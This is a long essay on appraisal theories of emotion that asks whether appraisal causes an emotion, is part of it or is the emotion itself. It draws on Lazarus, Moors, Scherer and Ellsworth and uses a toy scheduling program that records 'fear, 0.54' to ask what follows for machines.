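# Appraisal as Cause or Constituent of Emotion, and What Follows for Machines

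## What appraisal is, and a small program that computes it

In the psychology of emotion, appraisal is the process of evaluating an event's significance for an individual's concerns, which are the things the individual needs, wants or values. A student who opens an exam result takes it as good or bad news for her plan to study medicine, and whether she feels elated, ashamed or afraid depends largely on how she takes it.

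Theorists disagree about what that connection is. Some psychologists hold that appraisal causes the emotion. Others count it as one part of the emotion, and some philosophers argue that the emotion is itself an evaluation. In people the difference can seem to be only one of terminology, because the evaluation, the bodily upset and the feeling usually occur at about the same time. It matters more for software, which can compute an evaluation without the bodily upset or the feeling.

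### One event, several emotions

In unpublished work, the psychologist Klaus Scherer asked more than 3,000 working adults in different countries what they would feel if they overheard two friends at a party saying unpleasant things about them. Scherer and Moors (2019), in *The Emotion Process*, report that 42.8 per cent chose anger, 38.3 per cent sadness, 23.8 per cent contempt and 14.2 per cent good humour. No more than 5 per cent chose any one of worry, shame, guilt or fear. The figures add up to about 131 per cent because many people picked more than one emotion. Although everyone was asked about the same event, no single emotion was chosen by a majority. The percentages are a poor guide to what would happen at a real party, because people were imagining the scene and choosing from a fixed list of words. Scherer and Moors expect that an open question would produce an even wider range of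 answers, including no emotional reaction at all.

Different events can also cause the same emotion. Moors (2009), in *Theories of emotion causation*, points out that an insult, a computer crash and a knock on the head from a kitchen cabinet can all make a person angry. The crash that angers one user may make another panic, so no list of events can separate the frightening ones from the infuriating ones for everybody.

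Appraisal theorists deal with both facts by placing an evaluation between the event and the response. Two people who overhear the same remark may care about different things, or they may care about the same friendship and judge the remark's bearing on it differently. One may think the friendship is over and that she can do nothing about it, while the other thinks the friends have wronged her and intends to tell them so. The first is more likely to be sad and the second angry. Moors, Ellsworth and colleagues (2013), in *Appraisal Theories of Emotion*, claim that the relation between events and emotions varies but the relation between appraisals and emotions is stable, so the same appraisals lead to the same emotion, whoever makes them. They apply this to cultures as well as individuals, citing a study in which Japanese participants more often blamed themselves for bad outcomes and felt shame,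 while Americans more often blamed other people and felt anger.

Some defenders of this strong claim qualify it. Ellsworth (2013), in *Appraisal Theory*, supports it with the example of a nondescript man in a theatre lobby. To almost everyone he is part of the crowd, but the sight of him overwhelms the lover who had presumed him dead. Yet she doubts that anyone will ever complete the list of appraisals that matter. She thinks the known ones predict the general kind of emotion a person will have, but not its exact shade.

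### Concerns, variables, components and episodes

Moors and colleagues count everything an individual cares about as a concern, including needs, attachments, values, current goals and beliefs. A noise in the hall at night frightens a person who wants to be safe and thinks it may be a burglar, but it is not frightening in itself.

Appraisal requires an individual to detect that an event bears on a concern, a condition that Moors, in *Flavors of Appraisal Theories of Emotion*, treats as fundamental to appraisal theories. A heavy sleeper with a burglar in the hall is in danger but feels no fear because he has not detected the burglar. Detection need not be conscious or deliberate. Most appraisal theorists allow for at least two mechanisms. A rule-based mechanism works out the evaluation on the spot, and an associative one retrieves an evaluation stored from earlier encounters. If a person has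 time to think, she may weigh what an insult means for her plans and what she could do about it, but otherwise she relies on her memory of earlier insults. Some theorists also count unlearned reactions to stimuli such as a loud noise as appraisal, but others do not.

An appraisal variable is a respect in which an event is evaluated, and the result is an appraisal value. Five variables appear in most theories:

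- Goal relevance: whether the event bears on a concern, and how important that concern is.
- Goal congruence: whether the event furthers the concern or obstructs it.
- Certainty: how sure the individual is of what is happening or will happen.
- Agency: whether the individual, someone else or impersonal circumstances caused the event.
- Control: whether the individual can change the event or deal with its consequences. Many authors write "coping potential" for this.

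Moors and colleagues illustrate these variables with a woman who cannot sleep. Lying awake is incongruent with her goal of sleeping, and she attributes it to her neighbour, which sets the value of agency. Control is whether she can do anything about him, and because she is unsure, certainty is low.

The lists differ beyond this core. For example, Scherer includes novelty, but the American psychologist Richard Lazarus does not. Theorists also disagree about what values a variable can take. For Lazarus, an event is either congruent or incongruent with a goal, whereas Scherer and Ellsworth use a continuous scale. Two variables with two values each can distinguish only four emotions, while continuous variables set no such limit. A theorist who wants to explain only the handful of emotions with common names can use a shorter list than one who also wants to distinguish between kinds of irritation.

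Emotions differ in their patterns of appraisal values. In Lazarus's scheme, fear goes with an event that is relevant to a goal, incongruent with it and difficult to cope with. Magda Arnold, who introduced the term "appraisal" into emotion psychology, also took timing into account. She linked fear to a mismatch with one's goals that is still pending, and anger and sadness to one that has already occurred.

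Appraisal is also one of five components, the kinds of change that make up an emotional episode. The other four are an action tendency, a bodily response, expression or behaviour, and feeling. An action tendency is a readiness to act, such as to flee or attack, whether or not the act follows. The woman who hears the noise in the hall judges it a threat, becomes ready to hide or run, has a racing heart, holds still with wide eyes, and feels afraid. An emotional episode is the whole stretch of these related changes. Moors counts everything from the triggering event onwards as part of the episode, and notes that "episode" may therefore cover more than "emotion" does.

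An episode can have all five components without being emotional. The psychologist Nico Frijda gave the example of a bar of soap slipping through someone's fingers in the shower. The bather's readiness to act shifts, his body responds, he feels the change and he gropes for the soap, yet few theorists would call this an emotion. One explanation is that the soap matters only to a trivial goal, whereas appraisal theorists commonly require that the event affect a central concern. Other proposed tests are that the action tendency takes priority over whatever else the person was doing, or that the components become closely synchronized. All of these tests are matters of degree. As Moors concedes, anyone who draws a sharp line between emotional and unemotional episodes has to choose a threshold, and experiments cannot determine where it should be.

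### Where the idea came from

The idea that emotions depend on evaluations goes back to Aristotle. Reisenzein's *Arnold's theory of emotion in historical perspective* traces its modern form to Arnold's two-volume *Emotion and Personality* (1960), which drew on Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas when American psychology was dominated by behaviourism and paid little attention to inner experience. Arnold argued that knowing about an object arouses no emotion until a person also judges it good or bad for herself. She sorted emotions by whether the object is good or bad, whether it is present or still to come, and how hard it is to attain or avoid. In *Psychological Stress and the Coping Process* (1966), Lazarus narrowed the concept to the emotions of stress and supported it with experiments that did much to make it respectable. He distinguished a primary appraisal of what is at stake from a secondary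 appraisal of what one can do about it, but Reisenzein finds that these rest on the same three questions Arnold asked. In the 1980s Scherer, Frijda, Ira Roseman, and Craig Smith with Ellsworth each developed detailed sets of appraisal variables. As Ellsworth recalls, they wanted to show that joy, fear, anger and the other supposedly basic emotions break down into simpler elements. Her study with Smith covered 15 emotions, including pride, hope and frustration, which earlier theorists of basic emotions had largely ignored.

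### The scheduling program

An appraisal program is software that computes values on appraisal variables from a representation of events and goals. A very small one is enough to bring out the dispute. Imagine a scheduling program that has the goal of delivering a file by noon. Its designer has given this goal an importance of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. During the morning a server fails, and the program runs through these steps:

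1. It checks whether the failure affects any of its goals and finds one, delivery by noon, with importance 0.9. The event is goal-relevant.
2. It works out that the failure makes late delivery more likely. The event is incongruent with the goal.
3. It estimates the chance of missing the deadline at 0.6. The bad outcome is possible but has not happened.
4. It estimates its control at 0.2, since it has few ways to send the file without that server.
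5. It looks up the pattern (relevant, incongruent, still pending, low control) in a table and finds the word "fear".
6. It multiplies importance by likelihood, 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, and records "fear, 0.54".

The fifth step closely follows the pattern Lazarus gave for fear, with Arnold's condition that the harm still lies ahead. The multiplication is a convention of the example, though Moors reports that appraisal theorists expect a stronger emotion when a more important goal is at stake, and Lazarus tied the degree of threat to the strength of the motive. Multiplying is a simple way to make both importance and likelihood count. Control helps select the word but doesn't affect the number.

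Small changes in the inputs show that the program reproduces, on a small scale, what appraisal theory was designed to explain. If the file's importance were only 0.1, the result would be 0.06. A second program on the same server, with nothing due that day, would find no relevant goal and record nothing, even though the same event had happened to it. If noon passed with the file unsent, the likelihood would rise to 1 and the product to 0.9, but "fear" would no longer be the right word because the mismatch would now be actual. On Arnold's account, the table should then return something like sadness or anger.

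After the program writes its record, it does nothing else. It does not move the endangered delivery up the queue or look for another server, so its priorities do not change and it has nothing resembling an action tendency. It has no heart that could race or muscles that could tense. It has no face or voice, and it sends no alarm to its operators. No one knows of a feeling that accompanies the record. Of the five components, the program has at most the first, and even that depends on whether a number a designer typed in can stand in for something the program cares about.

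The output "fear, 0.54" could be an emotion, part of one, or only a record of what usually comes before one. Apart from whether the program feels anything, everything about it is already visible, and examining its code more closely would not settle which of these the output is. The answer depends on what an emotion is, and theorists disagree about that. William James (1890) identified emotion with the feeling component, while Frijda (1986) identified it with states of readiness to act. Scherer includes all or most of the components.

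Whether the program is afraid depends on how appraisal relates to emotion. On the causal reading, appraisal brings about an emotion distinct from it, so the program has computed the usual precursor of fear without producing fear. On the componential reading, appraisal is one component of an emotional episode and also drives changes in the others, so the program has at most one component of an emotion, and that component doesn't drive the changes it usually would. On the judgment-identity reading, an emotion is an evaluative judgment of a certain kind, so the program is afraid if its computation amounts to a judgment of that kind.

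## The difference between causing an emotion and being part of one

A cause brings about something distinct from itself. A dropped match sets fire to a haystack, but the match and the fire are two things, and on a wet day the same match would have gone out without lighting the hay. A part helps make up the thing it belongs to. Someone who has sung only the first verse of a song has sung part of it, but not the whole song. Identity is the relation a thing has to itself, often under two descriptions. If the tallest woman in an office is its accountant, anyone who has met the accountant has met the tallest woman, even if they don't know it.

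Philosophers usually distinguish causes from parts more strictly than people do in everyday speech. Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, quote David Lewis's rule that a cause and its effect must not overlap. In Lewis's example, speaking a whole sentence cannot cause speaking its first half. The two events are not identical, but they overlap because the first half is part of the whole.

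### Four claims about appraisal

These relations give four claims about appraisal and emotion, and Moors, in *Demystifying Emotions*, sorts theories along much the same lines:

- Appraisal only causes the emotion (the causal reading). A man evaluates a crouching tiger as dangerous, and this brings about his fear, which is something else, such as a feeling or a readiness to flee. Moors places Roseman, Reisenzein and Frijda's work of 1986 here.
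- Appraisal is only a part of the emotion. Fear might be the belief that one is in danger together with the desire to flee, with no claim that either produces the other. The philosophers Joel Marks and O. H. Green combine belief and desire in this way.
- Appraisal is a part of the emotional episode and causes the other parts (the componential reading). Many contemporary appraisal theorists hold this, Scherer among them.
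- Appraisal is the emotion (the judgment-identity reading). For the philosopher Robert Solomon, fear is the judgment that one is in danger. Ronald de Sousa's version has a perception of danger in place of the judgment.

Componential theorists can seem inconsistent when they call appraisal both a cause and a part of emotion. If appraisal is part of fear, it overlaps with fear, so by Lewis's rule it cannot cause fear. Ellsworth agrees with Frijda that an ingredient is not the same thing as a cause, but she points out that one thing can be both. Water, for example, can cause a seed to become a plant and is also an essential component of the plant.

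The example works for water as a kind of stuff, but the particular water that swells the seed in April may have left the plant by August. The componential reading needs the same appraisal to be both part and cause. A case from Craver and colleagues fits better. An action potential, the brief electrical pulse with which a neuron signals, has a rising phase, a peak and a fall. The rising phase causes the peak and the fall. It is also part of the pulse, so it cannot cause the whole pulse, because it would then have to cause itself. Similarly, a woman's judgment that there is a burglar in the hall can make her heart race and her legs tense, and all three can be part of her fear. The judgment cannot cause the whole of her fear, because her fear includes the judgment. When componential theorists say that appraisal causes emotion, they can only mean that it causes the rest of the emotion, which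 is a coherent claim.

### What the usual tests can show

Showing that appraisal comes first does not establish whether it causes an emotion or is part of one. Moors observes that causes come before their effects, but early parts also come before later parts without necessarily causing them. Suppose a laboratory found that people always evaluated a threat a fifth of a second before their hearts sped up. A causal theorist would say that the cause had preceded the fear, and a componential theorist would say that the first part of the fear had preceded the second. Even someone who thought appraisal was only a part could accept the result. The opposite finding would be more informative, because if the heart always sped up first, the evaluation could not have caused that change. However, such intervals are hard to measure.

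A second test is whether appraisal and emotion can exist apart. If a person can appraise a danger without being afraid, or be afraid without appraising one, then appraisal and fear are not identical. But a part can also exist without its whole, as a wheel can without its bicycle, so separability is compatible with both the causal and the componential reading. The test is also hard to apply because, as Moors notes in *Appraisal is Transactional, Not All-inclusive, and Cognitive in a Broad Sense*, nobody observes appraisal directly. Researchers infer it from responses that theorists often count as part of the emotion.

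Necessity does not distinguish causes from constituents either. A baker needs both flour and an oven to make a loaf, but only the flour becomes part of it. It is also very hard to prove that any cause is necessary. On the philosopher J. L. Mackie's analysis, a cause belongs to a set of conditions that together guarantee the effect. The set would not be enough without the cause, but the cause is not enough by itself, and a different set could produce the same effect. A lit match, dry hay and air are together enough to set a haystack on fire, but the match alone is not, and lightning could start the fire without it. To show that appraisal is a necessary cause of emotion, Moors points out, researchers would have to find it in every possible set of conditions sufficient for emotion, which she does not consider a realistic aim. Picking out one condition as "the cause" is also partly a matter of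 choice. Moors lists the stimulus and the person's goals, expectations and ability to cope as conditions that together produce an emotion. People tend to name the stimulus because it is what changed, although the other conditions are just as necessary.

Emotions produced by electrical stimulation of the brain would bear differently on whether appraisal causes emotion and whether it is part of emotion. Some researchers report that such stimulation can set off emotional responses and feelings when nothing has happened to provoke them. Moors is cautious about whether such evidence exists. If it does, she accepts that appraisal did not cause these emotions, but she denies that they would refute appraisal theorists' account of how emotions normally arise. Appraisal may be the remote cause, which normally activates a later link between stimulus and response, and the electrode may act on that link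 directly. Emotions could then still depend on appraisal in ordinary cases.

A theorist who considers appraisal an essential part of emotion cannot use that defence. An emotion cannot lack an essential part, so the theorist would have to either deny that the patient had an emotion or argue that the current had also produced an appraisal. Most appraisal theorists now avoid the problem by claiming only that appraisal is typical of emotion, which allows for marginal cases.

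Sufficiency is a bigger problem for the judgment-identity reading than for the others. If fear is the judgment that one is in danger, then anyone who makes that judgment is afraid, and a single person who made it without fear would be a counterexample. A defender can reply that the calm person's judgment was not of the right kind, but must then say what the right kind is.

A more direct method is to change one thing and see whether another changes. Moors describes a study in which Wiech and colleagues gave people painful electric shocks. In one condition, the participants could decide when a shock would end. In the other, the same people believed that another participant or a computer was deciding, although the shocks repeated the ones they had chosen. People reported less pain and fear when they had control. If the arrangement changed people's appraisals as intended, the result supports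 the view that appraising an event as controllable makes it less frightening.

The experiment does not show whether the appraisal was part of the fear. Moors notes that researchers can measure an emotion only by measuring one or more of its components, and here they measured reported feeling. An experiment on how appraisal affects emotion therefore tests its effect on some other component. Causal and componential theorists both expect such an effect, so finding one does not support either view over the other.

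### Mutual manipulability

In 2007 the philosopher Carl Craver proposed a test designed for parts. He wanted to know how neuroscientists find out that something is a working part of a mechanism, as opposed to something that merely happens to be inside it. He called this relation constitutive relevance. On his mutual manipulability criterion, as Craver and colleagues restate it, three conditions together are enough to establish it:

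1. The component is a part of the whole.
2. Some change to what the component does changes what the whole does.
3. Some change to what the whole does changes what the component does.

Their main example is a roundworm that backs away when something touches its head. If silencing a certain neuron stops the worm from reversing, and making the worm reverse causes the neuron to fire, then the neuron is a working part of the mechanism for reversing. Craver also used the criterion to exclude side effects. Blood flow in the brain rises while people perform a mental task, but preventing the rise does not stop them from performing it, so he concluded that the extra blood flow is not part of the mechanism.

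One could try the same with fear, first changing how much control a person thinks she has to see whether her fear changes, and then, in a second experiment, frightening her to see whether her appraisals change. Ellsworth cites evidence that emotions do alter later appraisals, so influence may well run both ways. But the first condition requires that the component already be a part, and whether an appraisal is part of fear is the point in dispute. Nobody can settle that by looking, as an anatomist can with the neuron in the worm.

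A more general problem is that the criterion relies on ideal interventions, which change one variable and can affect a second only through the first. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, argue that nobody can intervene on a whole like this. The worm's reversing consists partly of its neurons' firing, so an experimenter who makes the worm reverse changes some of its neurons directly, rather than only through the reversing. Krickel, in *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance*, defends the criterion against objections of this sort, but Craver himself has revised it.

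In the revised version, Craver and colleagues describe the worm's behaviour as a process with an input, the tap on the head, and an output, the backward movement. A working part is whatever lies causally between them. Three experiments can identify one. In the first, blocking the neuron during a tap alters or prevents the movement. In the second, stimulating the neuron without a tap produces the movement. In the third, the worm is tapped normally and the neuron is recorded firing. The activity blocked or stimulated in the first two experiments must also be of the same kind, and roughly the same size, as the activity recorded in the third.

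Baumgartner and Casini object that this turns being a part into a kind of causing, when the original criterion was meant to distinguish the two. They add that the new test cannot show that something is *not* a part. A person with two healthy kidneys can lose one without any change in the concentration of her blood, because the other compensates, yet both were working parts. *Rethinking interlevel experiments* (2026) similarly concludes that the revised test establishes only that one event leads to another through a third.

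Even a flawless version of the revised test would not settle the question about emotion. If the input is a threatening noise and the output is felt fear, appraisal may well lie between them, as causal theorists have always said. But an oven comes between the dough and the loaf without being part of the loaf. Passing the test would show that appraisal is part of the process that produces fear, which leaves open whether it is part of the fear itself.

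The opposite mistake is to assume that if two things are closely connected, one must be part of the other. Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, call this the coupling-constitution fallacy. They are arguing against the philosopher Andy Clark, who holds that a person's mind can extend into the things he uses. If a man always carries a notebook, consults it often and trusts what is in it, Clark would count the notebook as part of the man's memory. Adams and Aizawa reply that one thing can be coupled to another without being part of it. For example, the neurons that lead to a muscle make it contract, but they are not part of the muscle.

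Lassiter and Kagan (2013), in *The coupling-constitution fallacy*, argue that the charge that defenders of extended minds infer parthood from coupling fails. Whether or not Clark reasons this way, the inference is invalid, and it is tempting in the study of emotion. Even if appraisals of danger and feelings of fear rose and fell together in everyone ever tested, the appraisal could still be a cause of the fear and not part of it. Adams and Aizawa think that only a theory of what makes a process cognitive can determine whether a notebook is part of the mind. Similarly, deciding whether appraisal is part of an emotion requires an account of what an emotion is.

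### Emotion as a state and emotion as an episode

People often ask Ellsworth whether appraisals cause emotions, and she admits that her writings on this question have been unclear because her thoughts about it are unclear. Following Frijda, she holds that the answer depends on what one means by "emotion".

A man is daydreaming as he walks through a wood when he hears a crack above him. He stops, his heart slows for a moment and his eyes widen. He decides that a branch is about to fall on him and that he may not get clear in time. His heart now races, he feels afraid and he runs. If "fear" means the state he is in at the end, when he feels afraid and is ready to run, then his appraisals came before it and helped to cause it. If "fear" means the whole episode from the crack onwards, then the same appraisals are parts of it, and they also cause the later parts. What happened to him is the same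 under both definitions.

Ellsworth notes that merely appraising something as new comes with changes in heart rate, posture, attention and experience. We could call this the beginning of an emotion or a state that precedes it, but she regards the choice as an "arbitrary semantic preference" that no experiment could test. She herself counts a change in appraisal as already an emotional change. She also thinks the components of an emotion influence one another throughout, which makes it even harder to single out a cause.

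Much of the disagreement between causal and componential theorists is therefore about where to apply the word "emotion", but not all of it. Whether the man's evaluation made his heart race is a question of fact, and saying only that both belong to fear does not answer it. The judgment-identity reading also does more than choose where the episode starts, because its defenders hold that fear requires neither the racing heart nor the feeling.

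### The argument about machines

The scheduling program that recorded "fear, 0.54" can now go into an argument with two premises:

1. Premise 1: Appraisal is a cause of emotion, or only a part of it, or a part that also causes the other parts, or the emotion itself.
2. Premise 2: The program really appraises the server failure.
3. Conclusion: The program has a cause of emotion, or one part of an emotion, or one part of a kind that normally causes the others, or an emotion.

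The conclusion needs both premises, because premise 1 is not about any program and premise 2 does not establish what an appraisal amounts to. "Appraisal" must also mean the same thing in both. If premise 1 is about a full evaluative judgment and premise 2 is only about a calculation with scores, the conclusion does not follow.

If appraisal is a cause of emotion, the scheduling program may appraise without having an emotion, just as the match that fell on wet hay started no fire. If appraisal were sufficient by itself in all circumstances, the program would have the emotion too, but on Moors's account appraisal also needs links to responses and feelings, which the program lacks.

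If appraisal is only a part of emotion, the program has that part, but that is not enough for it to have an emotion. It also lacks an emotion on the componential reading, because it has no other components for appraisal to drive. An engineer could let the record reorder the program's queue and set off an alarm, which would give the program something closer to an action tendency and to behaviour. A componential theorist would then have to say how many components are enough.

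Making the judgment involved in fear guarantees being afraid only if the judgment and the fear are identical, not if the judgment is merely a cause or a part of the fear. If fear is a judgment of a certain kind and the program makes a judgment of that kind, the program is afraid, although it has no heart and perhaps no feelings. Nothing further has to happen, just as someone who meets the accountant has met the tallest woman in the office if they are the same person. A reader who finds the conclusion absurd has to deny either that fear is such a judgment or that the program makes one.

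The consequences of rejecting premise 2 depend on whether appraisal is part of an emotion or only causes it. If appraisal is the emotion or an essential part of it, a program that does not appraise has no emotion. If appraisal is only the usual cause, it remains open whether something else could cause the emotion in such a program, as the electrode may do in a brain.

Whether premise 2 is easy to accept depends on what counts as appraising. Moors defines appraisal by its function, which is to relate a stimulus and other conditions, such as goals, to values on appraisal variables. She leaves the mechanism open, so a program might meet her definition. Adams and Aizawa require any cognitive process to involve content that does not come from convention or from someone else's assignment. The importance value of 0.9 that a designer typed in might well fail that condition. Until someone examines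 what such programs compute, premise 2 remains an assumption, and the dispute is over premise 1.

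## Lazarus: appraisal as the cause of emotion

Richard Lazarus is the psychologist most closely associated with the claim that appraisal causes emotion. In *Cognition and Motivation in Emotion* (1991), he took what he called the strongest and most controversial position possible, that cognition is "both a necessary and sufficient condition" of emotion. He also held in that article that an emotion contains the appraisal that causes it, which a purely causal theorist would deny.

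### Six questions and a theme

Lazarus worked out the details with Craig Smith. Smith and Lazarus, in *Emotion and Adaptation*, divide appraisal into six variables. Two of them, goal relevance and goal congruence, make up primary appraisal. They determine whether an event counts as a harm or a benefit, but not which emotion follows, since anger, guilt and sadness can all follow a harm. The other four make up secondary appraisal:

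- Accountability: who deserves the blame for a harm or the credit for a benefit.
- Problem-focused coping potential: whether the person can act on the situation to improve it. This is close to control.
- Emotion-focused coping potential: whether she could adjust to the situation psychologically.
- Future expectancy: whether things are likely to get better or worse, for any reason.

Accountability is narrower than agency. An official who says he hates to do this but it is his job admits that he is causing the harm, but hopes that the blame will pass to his role. Smith and Lazarus class who caused what as knowledge, which produces no emotion until a person judges what it means for her. Two people can therefore agree on why they failed and feel differently about it. Lazarus gives the example of lack of effort, which seems to be a worse indictment than lack of ability in Japan, but which Americans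 often use to save face.

The answers to the six questions combine into a core relational theme, which sums up the kind of harm or benefit the person sees in her situation. Lazarus (1993), in *From Psychological Stress to the Emotions*, lists about fifteen emotions with a theme for each. The theme of sadness is an irrevocable loss, and that of anger is "a demeaning offense against me and mine". He divides fear into fright, whose theme is an immediate and overwhelming physical danger, and anxiety, whose theme is an uncertain threat. Smith and Lazarus think it is a psychobiological law that each theme results in its own emotion. So if, after an argument, one spouse feels slighted and the other thinks the marriage is in danger, the first should be angry and the second anxious.

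Lazarus is less clear about how the six answers relate to the theme. In a companion article, *Progress on a cognitive-motivational-relational theory of emotion*, he describes patterns of appraisal as producing the themes, which suggests two stages. In 1993 he calls the pattern and the theme complementary ways of describing one meaning, with the pattern giving the detail and the theme summarizing it. If so, the pattern does not cause the theme.

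### Anger and fear through the sequence

Suppose a man belittles his wife's work in front of their friends. Her standing with them matters to her, so the remark is relevant, and it is incongruent with what she wants. She holds him accountable because he could have kept quiet. Together these appraisals amount to seeing the remark as a demeaning offence, and she becomes angry. Her face flushes and she wants to hit back. If she then decides that he is ill and did not mean it, she no longer blames him, and Lazarus expects the anger to fade.

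Lazarus concedes that his account of anger is controversial. On the older frustration-aggression hypothesis, blocked goals can be enough for anger. Lazarus requires injured self-esteem and someone to blame, though he admits that research has not settled whether anger needs someone to blame. A man may seem angry when a kitchen cabinet door hits him on the head, even though the cabinet has not insulted him. Lazarus would have to say that the man is angry with a person, such as whoever left the door open, or that he is not really angry.

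Some evidence also counts against so strict a law. Parkinson reports in *Journeys to the Center of Emotion* that people who recall unreasonable anger describe less of the expected appraisal than people who recall reasonable anger. A later study that collected reports of anger as it arose also found less blaming of others in the unreasonable cases. As Parkinson notes, an appraisal theorist can reply that these people blamed someone without realizing it, or mistook frustration for anger. Either could be true, but the theorist would need a way to detect unnoticed blame without relying on the anger itself.

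The woman who hears a noise in the hall at night illustrates fear. Her safety is at stake, and an intruder would threaten it. She does not know whether anyone is there or what she could do about him. The theme is an uncertain threat, so she is anxious. If a man with a knife opens her door, the danger becomes immediate and concrete, and her anxiety turns to fright. If the noise turns out to be the cat, she feels relief. Accountability hardly matters to her fear, though blaming the intruder could also make her angry.

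Coping potential affects whether a person feels any fear at all. Lazarus argues that someone who is confident of avoiding a danger feels neither threatened nor anxious, even if she knows the danger is there. A climber on an easy route can therefore know that a fall would kill her and remain calm.

Lazarus thinks most appraisals are probably automatic, so the woman does not need to go through a checklist. It does not matter to him how someone arrives at the theme, as long as she does.

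### What "necessary and sufficient" commits him to

Lazarus uses "necessary" to mean that no emotion can occur without some kind of thought. This commits him to finding an appraisal behind every emotion, including those of infants and other animals, a claim that the psychologist Robert Zajonc disputed. It also commits him to an unusual view of drugs such as cocaine, which appears to cause euphoria by flooding the gaps between nerve cells with chemicals such as dopamine. Lazarus suggests that the drug makes people feel energetic, powerful and secure, and that they are euphoric because they appraise their situation accordingly. He has no direct evidence for this, but argues that nobody has shown the drug to work without appraisal, and that a single explanation of how emotions arise is simpler than two. The first point shows only that his view has not been disproved, and the second would matter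 more if the two explanations were otherwise equally good.

Lazarus makes the necessity claim easier to defend by allowing appraisals to be unconscious. He was nervous when his plane took off or landed, although he knew that flying was safe, and he concluded that a person can appraise the same flight as both safe and dangerous. A theorist could invent an unconscious appraisal whenever an emotion seems to lack one, but Lazarus had some independent evidence that such appraisals occur. In 1951 he and Robert McCleary paired some nonsense syllables with painful electric shocks, then flashed syllables on a screen too briefly for people to recognize them reliably. Even when people named the wrong syllable, their skin responded more strongly to those that had come with a shock. People can evidently distinguish a threat without being able to report it, but the experiment does not establish that they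 do so in every emotion.

Lazarus's use of "sufficient" is harder to interpret. He defines it as meaning that thoughts are capable of producing emotions, which a single example would prove. But he also says that appraisal is sufficient for emotion and knowledge is not. Since knowledge can also contribute to an emotion, he must mean something stronger. Combined with the psychobiological laws, his claim implies that anyone who appraises an event as a demeaning offence becomes angry. A counterexample would be someone who made that appraisal in full but had no anger, impulse or bodily change.

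Because the laws are psychobiological, they don't guarantee an emotion in an appraiser that is built differently. Smith and Lazarus present emotions as evolved solutions to the problem of surviving in a complicated environment, and the link between a theme and its emotion as part of how the creatures that evolved them work. Appraisal may then be sufficient for emotion only in the way that turning the key is sufficient to start a car, provided that the car has an engine.

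### What comes between appraisal and response

Moors groups Lazarus with Ira Roseman as theorists who try to explain the specific emotions named in ordinary language. She describes such a theory as having three steps. First, the appraisal values combine into a pattern, perhaps summed up by a core relational theme. Second, the pattern determines which emotion occurs. Third, that emotion activates the other components, possibly through a brain circuit dedicated to it. The same pattern leads to the same emotion in everybody, but people and cultures can differ in how they appraise events and in what they do with the resulting emotion. For example, two frightened people may both withdraw, one by hiding and the other by postponing a dentist's appointment.

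Moors sees a difficulty in the middle step. If fear consists of its components, and a racing heart is one of them, then fear can't set the heart racing, because the fear isn't complete until the heart is already racing.

She considers two answers. One is that "the emotion" in the middle is a single component, such as a general tendency to withdraw, which then leads to running or hiding. This removes the difficulty but gives "fear" two senses, a narrow one for the tendency and a broad one for the whole episode. Moors points out that it also makes the theory much like those in which appraisals act directly on action tendencies. Smith and Lazarus come close to this answer when they write that anxiety motivates people to avoid a threat without determining whether they flee, keep watch or attack first.

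The other answer is that the person, or some system in her brain, registers which emotion is called for, consciously or not, and that this activates the rest of the emotion. Moors regards this as a radically different theory, because on the rival accounts nothing has to be classified as fear before appraisal can act on the body. But it is unclear what the system would detect, since the fear does not exist yet. It can only detect the sort of situation that calls for fear, which Lazarus already captures with the core relational theme.

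It may be simpler to leave out the middle step, in which the emotion is a separate event between the theme and the response. Parkinson reads Lazarus as saying that a person's grasp of the theme is the immediate cause of the emotion. On that reading, the woman's sense of danger makes her heart race and readies her to run, and "fear" is the name for these effects, or for the sense of danger and its effects together. Lazarus can still keep his law that each theme has its own emotion.

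### Whether the cause is also part of the effect

Lazarus knew that he seemed to be calling appraisal both a cause of emotion and a part of it. He writes A for the appraisal and B for the bodily reactions and action tendencies, and says that an emotion is the combination AB. He says that appraisal is the cause of emotion "in a part–whole sense", and blames discomfort with this idea on the habit of assuming that A cannot also be B.

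That assumption is harmless, since nobody has to think that A is B. The familiar problem is that a part cannot cause the whole that contains it. Lazarus's text supports two replies. He can say, as componential theorists do, that A causes only B. Or he can appeal to time, as he does when he compares emotion to a motion picture rather than a still photograph. The wife's judgment that her husband has insulted her leads to her state a minute later, which includes a continuing judgment that he has done so. The earlier judgment is distinct from the later one, so nothing causes itself.

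Lazarus argues that appraisal is part of the emotion mainly by analogy with infection. A microbe causes a disease and remains part of it, and when the body destroys the microbe, the person is no longer sick. Similarly, an emotion ends when the appraisal behind it ends. Lazarus cites an experiment by Carlyle Folkins that fits this pattern. People waited between 30 seconds and several minutes for an electric shock, and those with the shortest wait showed the most stress. Those who waited three or five minutes had time to tell themselves that an academic researcher would not dare to injure them, and they were calmer.

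This supports the claim that an emotion depends on a continuing appraisal, but not that the appraisal is part of the emotion. Lazarus also quotes Jean-Paul Sartre's remark that flight in fear is always flight from something. Someone running from a fire differs from someone running home on a whim largely in what each takes to be happening. But appraisal could distinguish the two runners without being part of the fear, just as being caused by a flame distinguishes a burn scar from a surgical scar, though the flame is not part of the scar.

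Lazarus calls it a presumption that emotion includes cognition, and speaks of his decision to make the cause part of the effect, so he does not really claim to have proved the point. Smith and Lazarus define emotion in the same inclusive way, as a reaction that fuses evaluations and motives with impulses to act and bodily changes. The anthropologist Richard Shweder later questioned the ontological status of appraisal, or what sort of thing it is, in appraisal theories generally (*Comment: The Tower of Appraisals*, *Emotion Review*, 2014).

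"Causal" is therefore a fair description of Lazarus's explanation of emotion but a poor one of his definition. He thinks appraisal brings about the rest of the emotional response, and he counts both as the emotion, which puts him on the side of the componential reading. To get a purely causal theory from his work, one has to reserve the word "emotion" for the rest of the response, which he declined to do.

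### The scheduling program on Lazarus's terms

Lazarus would first change the word in the program's table to "anxiety", because the missed deadline is a possible harm and not an immediate physical danger. The program also lacks a value for emotion-focused coping potential, which is how well an individual could regulate the emotional state that a harm produces. A designer could not simply add one, because the number would not describe anything if the program has no such state.

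Suppose the program does appraise the server failure as a threat. If appraisal is only a cause of emotion and not part of it, the program so far has only a precursor of fear. If it does nothing further, the entry "fear, 0.54" is false as a report of fear, although it may correctly record the appraisal.

Anyone who accepts Lazarus's sufficiency claim without restriction must reject this and say either that the program is afraid or that it does not appraise. The restricted version, in which the laws hold for creatures with the right biology, avoids that choice but leaves open whether a differently built machine could be afraid.

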